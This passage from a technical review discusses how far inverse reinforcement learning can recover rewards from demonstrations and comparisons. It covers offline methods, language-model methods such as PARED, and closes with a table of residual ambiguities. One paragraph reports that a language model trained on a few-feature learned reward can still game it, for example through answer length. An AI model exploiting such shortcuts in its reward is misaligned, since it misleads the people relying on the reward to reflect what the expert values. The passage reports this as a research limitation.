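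Zeng and colleagues say they aim to recover the true reward, but their guarantee is about likelihood. With enough transitions for every state and action that the expert visits, the fitted policy comes close to the expert's. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. They present needing data only for the states and actions the expert visits as a saving. The saving is smaller than it sounds for an entropy-regularised expert, because such an expert has some chance of taking every action in every state it can reach.

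The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy, so adding a shaping term built for the learned dynamics does not change the likelihood. One number per state therefore remains undetermined.

The method still imitated the expert well. The table shows average scores on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The "medium" record comes from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" record adds expert data.

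| Robot | Cloning | Medium record | Medium-expert record | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,801 | 2,453 | 3,347 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,472 | 7,641 | 11,231 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 2,329 | 3,989 | 4,201 | 5,384 |

The method clearly outperformed behavioural cloning on two robots, but on a third, the hopper, it did so only with the better dataset. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned with one dataset to label the transitions in another, and got similar performance. Both datasets came from the same simulated robot, so this tested the reward on new data but not under new dynamics.

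Later papers on offline methods state the missing assumption explicitly. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) claims to recover a reward that remains useful after the dynamics change, provided that a suitable normalisation identifies it. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool the records of many agents with different rewards in one environment, such as commuters on one rail network. If a few shared patterns explain all their policies, what some commuters do at a station helps to predict what others would do there. Pooling therefore fills gaps in the data, but each new commuter also adds a new set of unknown soft values, so this method needs a normalisation too. It fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy in advance.

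### Demonstrations for language models

A language model's training data usually includes demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers. The standard way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the answers and is a form of behavioural cloning. Several groups have recently tried to learn a reward from them as well. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common structure as a contest, in which the reward is trained to separate the expert's answers from the model's while the model is trained to reduce the difference. *rePIRL* (2026) applies this idea to individual reasoning steps, training the reward and the policy together because solving the inverse problem exactly is intractable for a language model.

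Demonstrations reveal more about the reward than usual if a whole answer counts as one action and nothing follows it. The reward formula then loses its future term and becomes r(x,y) = λ log π(y|x) + V(x), which leaves one constant per prompt undetermined, as comparisons do. However, an observer would need the probability of every possible answer, but typically has only one answer per prompt. When each step has its own reward, as in *rePIRL*, there is again one free number for each unfinished text.

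*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) deals with the shortage of data by letting the reward depend on only eight features of an answer, which cover its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. The method, PARED, trains a logistic classifier on the features, their squares and their products to estimate the probability D that an answer came from the expert, and uses log D as the reward. PARED trains the language model on this reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point, and refits the classifier to the model's recent answers as training goes on.

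In the main experiments, the expert was GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The learner was a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Another language model judged whether each trained version's answers beat the original model's, and the win rates exclude ties.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
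| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and here it treated the expert's answers as preferred to the model's own. Its confidence interval overlaps slightly with PARED's. The last row is more informative because it shows that the fine-tuned model got worse when trained to maximise the two scores but improved when the weights on them were learned from the demonstrations. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone reached 64.6 per cent and fine-tuning alone reached 57.9 per cent.

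Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of classifier determines which differences between the expert and the model the reward can detect. Two answers with the same eight features get the same reward, even if the scoring model failed to detect that one is false. They add that using few features does not stop a model from gaming the reward, though it makes the shortcut easier to find. They study one such shortcut, which involves length.

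The reward also depends on the model being trained. Suppose the expert gives a cautious answer 90 per cent of the time and the model does so half the time. An ideal classifier gives a cautious answer a score of D = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and an incautious one 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. Once the model matches the expert, both scores become 0.5 and the reward no longer favours caution, although the expert's preferences haven't changed. A score like this is useful for training because it measures how the model still differs from the expert, but its final version doesn't show what the expert values.

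According to the overview, a recovered reward lets a model pursue the expert's goals even in situations that no demonstration covered. Any such ability must come from the restrictions on the reward, since the logarithm of the cloned policy is also a reward that fits the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues tried a second dataset and a second model, but for the second dataset they fitted a new reward to new demonstrations. That tests whether the method works elsewhere, but not whether a reward learned in one setting can be trusted in another.

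### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The table assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the judge or agent.

| Evidence | Remaining ambiguity | Can the reward be trusted in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from one regularised agent | One free number per state | Only if the new environment has the same shaping terms |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None for possible transitions | Yes, unless new transitions become possible |
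| Noisy comparisons of endless trajectories from one start | Shaping, and unreachable transitions | No |
| Comparisons of answers to one prompt | One constant per prompt | For ranking answers to a prompt, but not for comparing prompts or planning a conversation |
| An improving learner | One free number per state | No, unless the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics link all the states |
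| Demonstrations with learned dynamics | One free number per state, and distortion from the penalty | No, unless a correct normalisation fixes the reward |
| Many agents with different rewards in one environment | One free number per state for each agent | Only if the assumed normalisation is correct |
| Demonstrations for language models, with a few features | Anything the features miss, and a dependence on the model in training | Not established |
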